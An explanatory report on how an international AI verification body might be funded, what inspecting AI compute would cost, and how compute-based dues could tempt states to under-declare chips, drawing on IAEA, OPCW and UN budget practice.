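# Funding and self-reported data in international AI verification bodies

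## What an AI verification body would do and what it would need

An international AI verification body would check whether states follow the rules they have agreed on for developing artificial intelligence. No such body exists yet. Most proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check chemical stockpiles and plants.

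Verification bodies depend on their members for most of their money and data, and those members are also the states they inspect. A member can pay late or refuse to pay, and it can misreport what it owns or leave part of it out. With AI, the same states could easily cause both problems, since a handful of states hold most of the computing power and would probably owe the largest contributions as well.

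### What there is to verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The paper covers three things that governments might want to check about each other.

One thing an AI verification body would check is the location of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that hold them. In the low-tech version of this check, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave.

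Another question is whether those chips are carrying out a training run (the long computation that produces a model) above an agreed size. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, and inspectors test the register and examine what remains unexplained. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, they must then judge whether a forbidden run would fit into the remaining 720,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites, so several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a run too large for any one of them. A verifier may therefore have to watch fairly small data centres too, which would increase the number of sites and the cost.

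Governments may also want to know whether safety tests are authentic. If a state reports that a model passed a test of whether it would help someone build weapons, other states need to know that the tested model is the one in use and that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The second is harder to establish. Scher and Thiergart think that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluating models is young.

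Compute is the usual starting point because inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but nobody has a comparable way to measure what an AI model can do, and judging a capable model may take an equally capable judge. The scheme that Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it does not affect universities and small firms.

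The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for danger, and better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same chips. Baker and colleagues concede that even if a state proved it had trained a model with fewer operations than the limit, a separate argument would still be needed to show that the limit addresses the risk.

### The two models

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses inspections and accounting, which it calls safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state submits a declaration of its own material, sites and activities, and inspectors compare it with what they find. They have to check both that the declaration is correct, meaning the declared items are as the state described them, and that it is complete, meaning the state has declared everything it should have. The agency learned the difference in 1991, when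 inspectors uncovered a weapons programme in Iraq, whose declared sites had passed inspection for years.

The Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for states, grew out of that experience and gives inspectors access beyond the declared sites. In November 2026 the agency's board approved a text for Saudi Arabia that does not include the protocol, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Under that text, inspectors may go anywhere on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, but they may not make snap inspections elsewhere. This is reasonable for testing whether a state's declarations are correct but weak for testing whether they are complete.

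The OPCW has carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its members declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit. The inspectors also watched the destruction of the declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023. The industrial monitoring is more instructive for AI because most of the chemicals it covers have lawful uses, as AI chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites some writers who see the control of chemical precursors as a strong analogy for controlling compute.

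Neither organisation can punish anyone. Both rely on the consent of their members, and an AI body would almost certainly have to do the same.

### From declaration to enforcement

This example follows an invented body through one year, using illustrative figures. Its members have declared 200 sites, and it has a budget of €120 million and can carry out 74 in-depth inspections that year.

At the start of the year, each member declares its data centres, the number and type of chips in them, and the large computations they have run. This step costs the body little because the members do most of the work. The body needs staff to chase missing entries and a secure place to keep the files, but at this stage it depends entirely on the members for data.

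Most of the money goes on checking, including inspectors' salaries, travel, instruments and perhaps secure computers for re-running part of a declared computation. With 74 inspections a year for 200 sites, the body can inspect 37 per cent of them annually if it visits none twice, so an average site will be inspected about once every 2.7 years. The inspected state still has a lot of influence over the process, because it lets the inspectors in, hands over the logs and makes its engineers available for interview.

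A visit to a declared site also reveals little about undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts, showing that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. For the second part, the body needs evidence from other sources, such as trade records, whistleblowers or the intelligence services of other members. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium after other states gave it intelligence, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this case as a precedent.

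Inspectors may then find a discrepancy. Suppose a state has declared 40,000 chips at a site and the inspectors count 38,500. The missing 1,500 may be broken, in transit, recorded wrongly or in a hidden building. To work out which, analysts will normally start by asking the state. The body therefore needs the state's data a second time, and the government now knows what is being investigated. If the state refuses to answer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could treat the refusal as a violation, much as the nuclear regime does.

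The staff can report a finding, but the member states decide whether it shows a violation. At the IAEA, a board of 35 states votes and may refer a case to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. A meeting costs little compared with an inspection, but the accused state may take part in the decision and may also pay a large part of the budget.

Finally, enforcement is up to governments, which can impose sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. They bear most of the cost of these measures. The verification body then needs inspectors and access again to confirm that the violation has stopped.

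The body therefore relies on a state's data at the start and on its cooperation whenever a question arises. It spends the most in the middle of the process, on checking and analysis. If funds run short, states will keep submitting declarations and meetings will still take place, but the body will carry out fewer inspections. An underfunded body could look much like a working one for some time while unchecked claims accumulate.

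### How the money arrives

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) sorts the income of international organisations into compulsory payments by members, voluntary contributions and the organisations' own earnings, such as audit fees.

An assessed contribution is a compulsory payment that each member owes every year under an agreed formula. A voluntary contribution is money that a government or other donor chooses to give, and it is earmarked if the donor limits its use, for example to inspections in one region. Assessed contributions are the steadier source, but only if members pay them reliably. Sums still unpaid after the due date are arrears. Some members fall into arrears because they are poor or their national budget process is slow. Others withhold, which means they deliberately keep back all or part of what they owe, usually to press a demand.

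An organisation keeps a working capital fund, a cash reserve that covers spending until contributions come in. The hypothetical body spends €10 million in an average month and has to pay its inspectors in January, regardless of when its largest member contributes. The size of the fund determines how long the body can wait for that contribution.

### What has been proposed

The literature on possible AI institutions is already large. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Maas and Villalobos counted seven distinct models in 2023, and the IAEA was one of the most frequent examples for the models that would enforce standards. The paper itself favours a multilateral body that would combine IAEA-style oversight with secure devices attached to the chips. These devices would certify compliance on the spot without exporting sensitive data.

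The 2025 superintelligence agreement mentioned above, one of the more fully drafted schemes, would create a Coalition Technical Body to handle declarations, monitoring data, inspections and registers. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered. This arrangement openly reflects the distribution of power. It would let the two rivals check each other without trusting an international staff, but it would give every other member less access to the evidence than those two have.

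Other authors would rely less on an organisation of states. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes many independent evaluators under an overseer that decides who qualifies and checks samples of their work. The overseer need not be governmental and should not do evaluations itself. It may need insulation from political shifts and from the funding restrictions that governments impose on their own agencies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise hold that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

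*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects critics' objections to the nuclear model. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, AI develops faster than institutions adapt, private companies carry out much of the work, and states don't share a view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. These are serious objections to the idea that a copy of the IAEA would be enough, but weaker objections to the narrower claim that an AI body, if states ever wanted one, would need declarations, inspectors and a budget.

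The technical side of the plans is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and say that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The layers that rely on people could start soonest.

There is much less to read on finance. Curl complains that proposals for an AI organisation often neglect funding altogether, and his article provides cost ranges drawn from the budgets of 20 existing organisations. He expects politics to be a larger obstacle than money for a body that enforces standards, and he asks why a country that can write export controls with a few allies would defer to an "IAEA for AI". Scher and Thiergart similarly concede that domestic regulation might be enough for a while if strong export controls and very strong security kept the United States ahead.

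The point is a strong one, but it mostly concerns whether such a body is created. Once the body exists, a large member that has become less supportive can pay late instead of leaving, and the politics that Curl describes then affect the body's finances.

### The position in late 2026

Existing arrangements are looser. Several countries have national institutes that test AI models. Curl described these institutes in 2024 as a decentralised network whose members share information but don't have to reach consensus and have no formal procedures for coordination. None of them has a right to inspect another country's data centres.

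On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. The companies agreed to maintain technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord concerns what companies do domestically and does not have states declare anything to each other.

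The US–China dialogue announced a few days earlier is the closest thing to an arrangement between the two leading powers. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Such a channel would be useful in a crisis, but each government would choose what to send, and the other would have no way to check it.

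Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. News coverage to the end of November did not report a formal session of the dialogue.

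It's hard to say how far Washington would go. Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA reported that he had also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In the same week his administration took the unilateral route Curl had in mind, tightening the limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad.

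The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and has scheduled an informal session of the General Assembly for 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, national governments write and enforce the rules, and independent evaluators verify compliance. Who would have the power to enforce those duties remains unsettled.

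## What verifying AI development would cost

The yearly cost of an AI verification body can be estimated by looking at what similar organisations spend or by pricing each part of the work. Both methods suggest a cost in the low hundreds of millions of euros at most, although each leaves out items that could be large.

### Estimates from existing organisations

Curl sorted the 20 organisations whose budgets he reviewed into six groups by function, and estimated what an AI organisation with each function would cost. A verification body belongs in his group for enforcing standards, which he put at $50–500 million a year, the same as political coordination. His estimates for the other groups were $5–50 million for building scientific consensus, $100 million to $1 billion for managing systemic risks and crises, and $1–10 billion each for joint research and sharing AI's benefits.

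This range is too wide to be of much use to a finance ministry drawing up a budget, but it does exclude some possibilities. Curl mentions proposals for AI organisations with budgets above $100 billion, but no existing inspectorate costs close to that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs on $10 million a year with volunteer scientists, but a verification body could not, because its inspectors would work full time and need salaries.

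Budgets are also an imperfect measure of cost, because they record what members agreed to pay. Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* describes how IAEA members have pressed for budgets with no real growth since the 1980s, while the number of places under safeguards has gone up. An estimate for AI based on the IAEA's budget will therefore carry over any underfunding. The estimate should also count only the 39 per cent of the operating budget that goes to verification, because the IAEA also works on cancer treatment, food and reactor safety. The whole operating budget is about two and a half times what the agency spends on verification.

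### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million of operating money and €1.0 million of capital spending to nuclear verification. It also lists €51.3 million of verification work and equipment that must be funded from outside the regular budget. By the IAEA's figures, verification therefore needs €223.7 million, and the regular budget provides about 77 per cent of that.

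In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors had spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Dividing the €172.4 million in the regular budget by 14,000 gives roughly €12,000 per day. This covers inspectors' pay and travel, as well as the work of other staff who analyse samples and satellite images, maintain the instruments and evaluate states' declarations.

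Press figures for the number of inspectors need some care. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write of some 800 IAEA inspectors, which is close to the size of the agency's whole safeguards department. According to an IAEA bulletin, the department has about 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. Elsewhere the IAEA mentions around 385 designated inspectors, who presumably include people who are entitled to inspect but seldom travel. The number used affects cost estimates, because 14,000 days divided among 800 inspectors is fewer than 18 each, but if the core group does nearly all the travelling, its members each spend about 51 days a year in the field.

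The chemical inspectorate is cheaper. The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 inspections of industrial plants, although late payments by members can prevent it from spending the full sum in time. Dividing the verification money by the number of industrial inspections gives about €158,000 each, but the true average is lower because the money also pays for checks on chemical weapons and former weapons factories. For 2027 the OPCW plans 31 more industrial inspections with only about €1 million more for verification. This suggests that extra inspections are fairly cheap once a body has its staff and equipment, although other budget changes may have kept the increase down.

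The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected test site because its treaty has not entered into force. It spends its money mainly on a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors and on the staff who analyse the signals. Its budget has long been about $130 million a year, more than the OPCW's, so a body that makes almost no visits can still be expensive.

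### A budget from the bottom up

The hypothetical body with 200 declared sites makes 74 in-depth inspections a year, a number that depends on its target probability of catching a false declaration. If it sends ten inspectors for ten days each time, each inspection takes 100 inspector-days. All 74 take 7,400 inspector-days, or 74 days in the field for each of 100 inspectors.

Inspectors at a large data centre would have to count the chips, test the register of what they have computed and interview engineers. The effort would probably be closer to that of an IAEA check of the full inventory of a large nuclear facility than to that of a visit to a nuclear power plant. The inventory check may need up to 10 inspectors for 7 to 14 days, while a power plant visit lasts between four and ten hours.

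| Item | Yearly cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | €25 million | 100 people at €250,000 each, including travel and training |
| Analysts | €25 million | 100 people at the same rate |
| Equipment and secure facilities | €30 million | Instruments, cameras, protected offices and data stores |
| Computing for tests | €20 million | Re-running parts of declared computations and testing models |
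| Overhead | €20 million | Management, legal work, recruitment and buildings, at 20 per cent of the items above |
| Total | €120 million | |

The total comes to about €16,000 per day in the field. The IAEA would spend almost the same amount per field day if it had the full €223.7 million it says verification needs, so the example is at least plausible as a whole.

However, some of the items look too low. Seventy-four days in the field is a lot to ask of an inspector who must also travel, prepare and write reports. At the IAEA's rate of about 51 days per inspector, the body would need 145 inspectors instead of 100, which would add €11 million before overhead. The overhead also looks low. The IAEA's administrative programme adds about 28 per cent to the cost of its other programmes, even though verification already carries a separate charge for shared services. Correcting both items raises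 the total to about €142 million.

The allowance of €250,000 per person seems adequate for ordinary international staff. If the IAEA's safeguards department spends 74 per cent of its budget on staff, as the agency does overall, its 870 employees cost an average of about €146,000 each. The allowance therefore leaves about €100,000 per person for travel, training and higher pay. The staff numbers in the example are less generous. The IAEA has more than two other safeguards staff for every inspector who regularly travels, but the hypothetical body has one analyst per inspector and must pay for all other staff from its budget for equipment, computing and overhead.

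Curl's comparison for computing is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that produces cutting-edge research while spending only $30 million a year on computing. He also points out that studying AI risks often requires only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, which is far less than training a new one takes. A budget of €20 million is reasonable on that basis, provided the body doesn't try to repeat large parts of the training runs it checks.

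The table covers a year in which the body is already running. It leaves out the costs of constructing secure buildings and of the research needed to make untested verification methods work. Either could require large payments before the first inspection, and any figure for the research would be a guess because many of the methods are still at an early stage.

### What could make AI dearer or cheaper to verify

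Staff are the most obvious extra cost. An AI verification body would need people who understand large training runs well enough to notice when an operator is hiding one, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Curl warns that demand for AI talent and computing is high enough to price even groups of countries out of some joint research. If the invented body had to pay its inspectors and analysts twice as much, its budget would rise from €120 million to €180 million.

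Higher pay wouldn't solve the problem immediately. The IAEA receives around 250 applications a year for inspectors' posts and hires 15 to 25 people, who train for five or six months before they visit a facility. At that pace, recruiting 100 inspectors would take four to seven years, even if none left. An AI body could recruit faster if governments lent it experts from their own testing institutes, but those experts would have close ties to the states under inspection.

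Hardware is another likely reason for higher costs. In *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024), the IAEA estimated that it would need €87.1 million between 2026 and 2033 to replace safeguards equipment and software, including surveillance systems, hand-held radiation detectors and mass spectrometers. That is about €11 million a year, even though many nuclear plants operate for decades. It also expected to need €6.4 million between 2025 and 2027 to prepare for inspections at one new fuel plant in Japan. AI chips and the networks that connect them change much faster than nuclear plants, so a device that records what one generation of chips is doing may not work on the next. The invented body's €30 million for equipment and secure facilities could run out quickly if it had to redesign its instruments every two or three years.

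The body would also have to protect the information it collected. The OPCW set aside €1.75 million in 2026 for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security, on top of €4.1 million it had already committed or was about to commit. Part of the money is for improvements to its headquarters, which demonstrators broke into in 2021. An AI verification body might hold records of what thousands of chips had computed, and perhaps copies of the models, which companies and intelligence services would have reason to steal. It would probably need stronger protection than the OPCW, and it might need separate secure facilities in several countries if governments refused to let sensitive data leave their territory.

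Computing costs could vary the most, because the amount of computing the body needs depends on how it checks. Sampling a small part of a training run costs little compared with the run itself. If technical problems or determined cheating forced the body to use five times as much computing, computing costs would rise to €100 million and the total to €216 million. Doubling staff pay as well would bring the total to €276 million, still within Curl's range for enforcing standards.

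Other features of AI could make verification cheaper. The IAEA works at more than 1,300 locations, whereas the hypothetical body would cover 200. Curl estimates that only around 40 companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. Large data centres are also hard to move and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors would at least know where to find most of the declared chips.

Remote monitoring could reduce the number of inspectors who have to travel. The IAEA already receives data from instruments at nuclear sites and plans to use more of them. If cameras and sensors allowed the hypothetical body to send five inspectors instead of ten, it would need half as many inspectors and could save €15 million, including overhead. That is only an eighth of its budget, and some of the saving would have to go to the sensors and to analysts who interpret the data.

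The number of sites could also grow, since developers are learning to spread training over smaller data centres. Doubling inspections to 148 would add about €30 million if the other items stayed the same. More inspections would also produce more data to analyse, but the cost would still rise more slowly than the number of inspections. Technical difficulty is therefore a greater risk to the budget than the number of sites, at least until there are many hundreds of sites.

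### Whether money is the main obstacle

Verification would cost very little compared with AI development. Curl noted in 2024 that large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. The invented body's €120 million is about 0.1% of €100 billion. A single government can afford a similar sum. Britain's AI Safety Institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million) when Curl wrote, roughly 13 times the $10 million of its American counterpart. The American economy is far larger than Britain's, so the difference owed more to what each government wanted from its institute than to what it could afford.

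Curl argues that politics is the larger obstacle, partly because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the hardware supply chain, so their governments have little reason to hand control over it to an international organisation. A government may also fear that inspectors will leak its companies' secrets. A larger budget could pay for better security, but a government that objects to foreign inspectors in principle would still object. More money also can't quickly produce a reliable test of what an AI model can do if the science doesn't yet exist.

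Funding would still matter after a verification body was set up, because companies' spending on data centres is a poor guide to what foreign ministries will pay for inspections. Companies expect a return on their investment, whereas verification lowers the risk for everyone, so each government would like the others to pay for it.

Even a small verification budget can be hard to fund, as the IAEA's recent budgets show. Its members pay €172.4 million a year for nuclear verification, a small sum for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA proposed raising its budget for 2026 and 2027 only in line with prices, by 3.8 per cent a year. Its members agreed to no increase, which took €51.0 million out of the proposed budget over the two years. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries speaking with China, pointed out that the draft update for 2027 again left out the adjustment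 for prices and so meant another reduction of 3.8 per cent.

Most of these governments could have afforded the increase, so a low price does not guarantee that members will pay. Political will affects the size of a verification body's budget as well as the decision to create it. Even half of the hypothetical body's €120 million would be a minor expense for a country with a large AI industry. If such a country failed to pay, the cause would more likely be politics or slow budget procedures than hardship.

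## How members could divide the bill

Most UN organisations start from national income when they set each member's share of the budget. A few charge each member according to its share of the regulated activity, which for an AI body would probably mean its share of AI compute. The two methods would produce very different bills, because compute is much more concentrated than income.

### The United Nations scale

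The UN General Assembly fixes each member's percentage of the regular budget for three years at a time, broadly according to capacity to pay. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the calculation, which starts with each state's gross national income in dollars, averaged over several years. For poorer countries that borrow from the World Bank, officials subtract 12.5 per cent of external debt, on the assumption that a country repays its debt over eight years. Each state's provisional share of the bill is its share of all members' income after these deductions.

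States whose income per head is below the world average, which was about $11,000 for the 2022–2024 scale, then get a discount. The discount is 80 per cent of the percentage by which the state falls short of the average. In the committee's example, the average is $5,000 and a country has $1,000 per head. It is 80 per cent short, so its share falls by 64 per cent. If it had started with 1 per cent of the bill, it would owe 0.36 per cent, and richer states would cover the other 0.64 per cent.

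Finally, the scale limits each member's share to between 0.001 and 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent. The other members pay whatever the 22 per cent ceiling takes off the largest payer's share.

The UN's ceiling fell from 39.89 per cent in 1946 to a third in 1954, 25 per cent in 1974 and 22 per cent in 2001. Findlay (2016) reports in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* that the US Congress had lowered the American contribution to UN organisations to 22 per cent in 1999, two years before the UN adopted the same figure. The ceiling seems to depend at least as much on what the largest payer will accept as on what it can afford.

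The scale also relies on self-reported data, since most of the income figures come from questionnaires that governments fill in. When a government doesn't reply, UN statisticians use sources such as the World Bank. The 2022–2024 scale used incomes from 2014 to 2019. That delay is tolerable for national income, which changes slowly, but a compute formula with the same delay would charge members based on badly outdated figures for the industry.

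### How the IAEA adapts it

The IAEA adjusts the UN percentages because the two organisations have slightly different members. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the largest payer's rate at 25 per cent instead of 22, leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 per cent and multiplies everyone else's UN rate by about 0.962. Because the United States pays three points more, most other members' bills are nearly 4 per cent lower. Findlay says that Congress exempted the IAEA from its 1999 cut, which he reads as a sign of how much Washington valued the agency.

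The IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025) lists what each country owes to the regular budget for 2026. The United States owes 25.005 per cent, or €94.5 million plus $15.3 million, and China owes 19.242 per cent. Japan comes next with 6.667 per cent.

The odd 0.005 per cent in the American share is left over from a discount called shielding. Safeguards costs rose sharply after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and developing countries complained that they were paying for inspections of an industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. In 1971 the IAEA's members agreed to charge poorer states less for safeguards and the richest states more. By Findlay's figures, shielded members saved over €6.1 million in 2015. China saved nearly €1.8 million of that, while the United States paid an extra €2 million.

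The agency began phasing the system out in 2006, over periods of up to 25 years. By 2026 only the group with the longest phase-out, mostly least developed countries, still had a discount, paying 88 per cent of their normal safeguards share. The American surcharge had shrunk to about €28,000 a year.

Shielding protected poor members, but its categories became outdated. Greece lost its discount in 2012, in the middle of its debt crisis, and the rules didn't allow it to be restored. Saudi Arabia, which was richer per head, still had one when Findlay wrote. China kept its discount until 2024, long after it had become the world's second-largest economy. An AI body would probably face the same complaint that the IAEA's developing members made in 1971, and any relief it granted would need regular review.

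### Charging by activity

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, bases each member's dues on the tonnage of its merchant fleet. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses each member's share of international trade. Curl treats both as good examples of dues based on how much each member benefits.

Dividing the bill by trade spreads it more evenly than dividing it by income. According to the WTO's *Budget, finance and administration* (2023), the United States owed 11.667 per cent of that year's contributions, China 10.758 per cent and Germany 7.191 per cent. Singapore owed 2.499 per cent, more than five times its share of the IAEA's 2026 budget, because it trades so much for its size. No WTO member owes close to a quarter of the total, so the organisation can follow trade shares closely without depending heavily on one or two governments. Dividing the bill by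 AI compute would concentrate it and create that dependence.

Tonnage is an activity measure that can be a poor guide to who profits from the activity. Liberia's flag covers 18.1 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, according to the ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, and many of the other large registries are also in small developing countries. Shipowners choose these flags from abroad and can change them. Lloyd's List attributes much of the recent growth in Singapore's fleet to ships that left the Hong Kong flag ahead of a planned American port fee.

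Members would have to decide whether a chip counts towards the state where it is located, the state whose company owns it or the state whose company rents it. Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, so a different government would pay for the same chip under each rule. Moving a data centre to another country is harder than changing a ship's flag, but a company could build its next data centre in a country with lower dues, although the dues would be tiny compared with the data centre's electricity bill.

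### Whether inspection is a benefit

Curl favours charging members by benefit. Governments dislike compulsory dues because the expense recurs every year and they don't control it directly, but he argues that they will accept dues more readily if the organisation clearly demonstrates its value. Charging the most to those who benefit the most helps to demonstrate that value, so an AI organisation should choose a measure of benefit that suits its function.

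For a joint research body, he suggests basing each member's dues on the number of its researchers or their papers. Under that rule, Italy would pay more than Germany at CERN, the European physics laboratory, because Italians make up 16.1 per cent of its personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent. He would cap each member's dues and hire staff on merit so that members could not manipulate the formula.

Governments dislike compulsory dues, and it is unclear whether they pay more willingly when dues are based on how much they benefit. The United States, usually the WTO's largest contributor, was at least a year behind with its dues in early 2026, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. A government can also deny that it benefits, even if the formula implies that it does.

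The argument is harder to apply to inspections. A member of CERN gets research for its money, but inspections take up the inspected state's time and expose its secrets. The state's gains are mostly indirect. It can show rivals that it is keeping the rules, which may persuade them to do the same, and it learns whether they are. States with no AI industry also learn whether others are keeping the rules, without having to admit inspectors themselves.

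Findlay considered charging IAEA members according to how much nuclear electricity they generate, but concluded that this was a "poor proxy" for benefit. Japan had shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident and would have owed nothing, although it still depended on the agency and its reactors remained under safeguards. Australia has no nuclear power stations, but it exports uranium and needs safeguards to assure the public that none of it ends up in weapons.

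A compute formula would also be unusual compared with IAEA funding, because the largest payer would mostly be paying for inspections of itself, while the IAEA's largest payer, the United States, pays for assurance about other countries. In 2013 the United States supplied about €57.9 million for safeguards, including voluntary contributions, or roughly a third of the total. The agency spent almost nothing on inspecting the United States, because nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities. Safeguards in Iran cost about €12.1 million more than Iran contributed.

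A better justification for charging by compute is that states with large AI industries create most of the risk and most of the inspectors' work, so they should bear most of the cost. Developing countries used the same reasoning in their 1971 complaint. The principle is fair, but it doesn't make dues attractive to the states that would owe the most, as Curl's argument was meant to do.

### Dividing €120 million by compute

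Suppose a verification body with a budget of €120 million charges its members in proportion to their AI compute. State A has 75 per cent of all members' compute, state B has 15 per cent, and the other members together have 10 per cent. Without a ceiling on contributions, A owes €90 million, B owes €18 million and the others owe €12 million in total.

Few organisations would accept that much dependence on one member, and A's legislature would probably object too. The constitution of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, caps any member's share at 25 per cent, as the IAEA's base rates do. Under the same cap, A owes €30 million. Dividing the remaining €90 million among B and the others in proportion to their compute would give B €54 million. That also exceeds the cap, so B pays €30 million and the others pay €60 million.

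The others now pay half the bill but have only a tenth of the compute. If the world's compute is divided into 100 units, they pay €6 million per unit, while B pays €2 million and A pays €0.4 million. A discount for the poorest would raise the bill for the rest of the group, since neither A nor B can pay more under a strict ceiling. The IAEA avoided this problem by letting the United States pay slightly more than 25 per cent.

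| Method | A | B | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, no ceiling | €90 million | €18 million | €12 million |
| Compute, 25 per cent ceiling | €30 million | €30 million | €60 million |
| Compute, 40 per cent ceiling | €48 million | €43.2 million | €28.8 million |
| Half by compute, half by income | €60 million | €21 million | €39 million |

A ceiling of 40 per cent, about where the UN began, helps the smaller members but leaves A and B with nearly equal bills, although A has five times as much compute. The last row assumes that A and B owe 25 and 20 per cent of the half of the budget divided by income, close to the two largest shares at the IAEA. This mixture does not cap any member's total share, and A still pays half the budget. But members with more compute pay more, and smaller members pay less than under the 25 per cent ceiling.

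These methods all leave the same problem unsolved. If a country with a large share of the compute pays in proportion to it, the body can't function without that country's money. If it pays less, countries with few chips have to pay for inspecting countries with many, which they may reasonably question.

### Paying less by declaring less

A compute formula gives members a financial reason to under-declare. Suppose there is no ceiling and A hides 10 of its 75 units. A then declares 65 of a total of 90 units, so its dues fall from €90 million to about €86.7 million. The other members pay the remaining €3.3 million without knowing why their dues rose.

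The saving is small because hiding compute also shrinks the total used to calculate A's share. B would save much more by doing the same: if it hid 10 of its 15 units, its dues would fall by €11.3 million, from €18 million to €6.7 million. The state that matters most therefore has the weakest financial incentive to hide compute.

Under the 25 per cent ceiling, A saves nothing by hiding 10 units, because its bill falls only if it hides more than 70 of its 75. But the ceiling increases what small members gain by underreporting. A country with one unit that hides half of it saves about €0.6 million of a €1.2 million bill without the ceiling, and about €2.8 million of a €6 million bill with it. Most of these countries have too little compute for a large training run, though a developer could still use an undeclared data centre in one of them as one of several sites.

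Under-declaring would save A €3.3 million, which is trivial next to the value of the compute it would be hiding. Given what companies spend on data centres, a tenth of the world's AI compute must be worth tens of billions of dollars. So if A under-declares, it will almost certainly be for military or commercial reasons, and changing the formula won't stop it.

Tying dues to declarations could still do some damage. Each time inspectors corrected a state's figures, they would also change every other member's bill, so a technical question about how to count older chips could become an argument about money. The inspected state would have one more reason to contest the result. Dues would also give states a reason to declare less, adding to the incentive to hide a forbidden programme instead of offsetting it.

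It would be safer to base most of the bill on national income and the rest on a rough measure of compute. Members could sort themselves into a few broad compute bands, using production and trade records as well as declarations, and keep the bands fixed for a year or two. A state near the edge of a band would still have an incentive to understate its compute, but small corrections to other states' figures would not change anyone's dues. National income figures also come from governments, but governments compile them for many other purposes, and a verification body would not need to inspect them.

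### Votes and money

Members that pay more usually want a say in proportion to their contributions. Curl suggests that an AI organisation could instead give each member one vote regardless of its contribution, as CERN does, so that developing countries have a larger voice.

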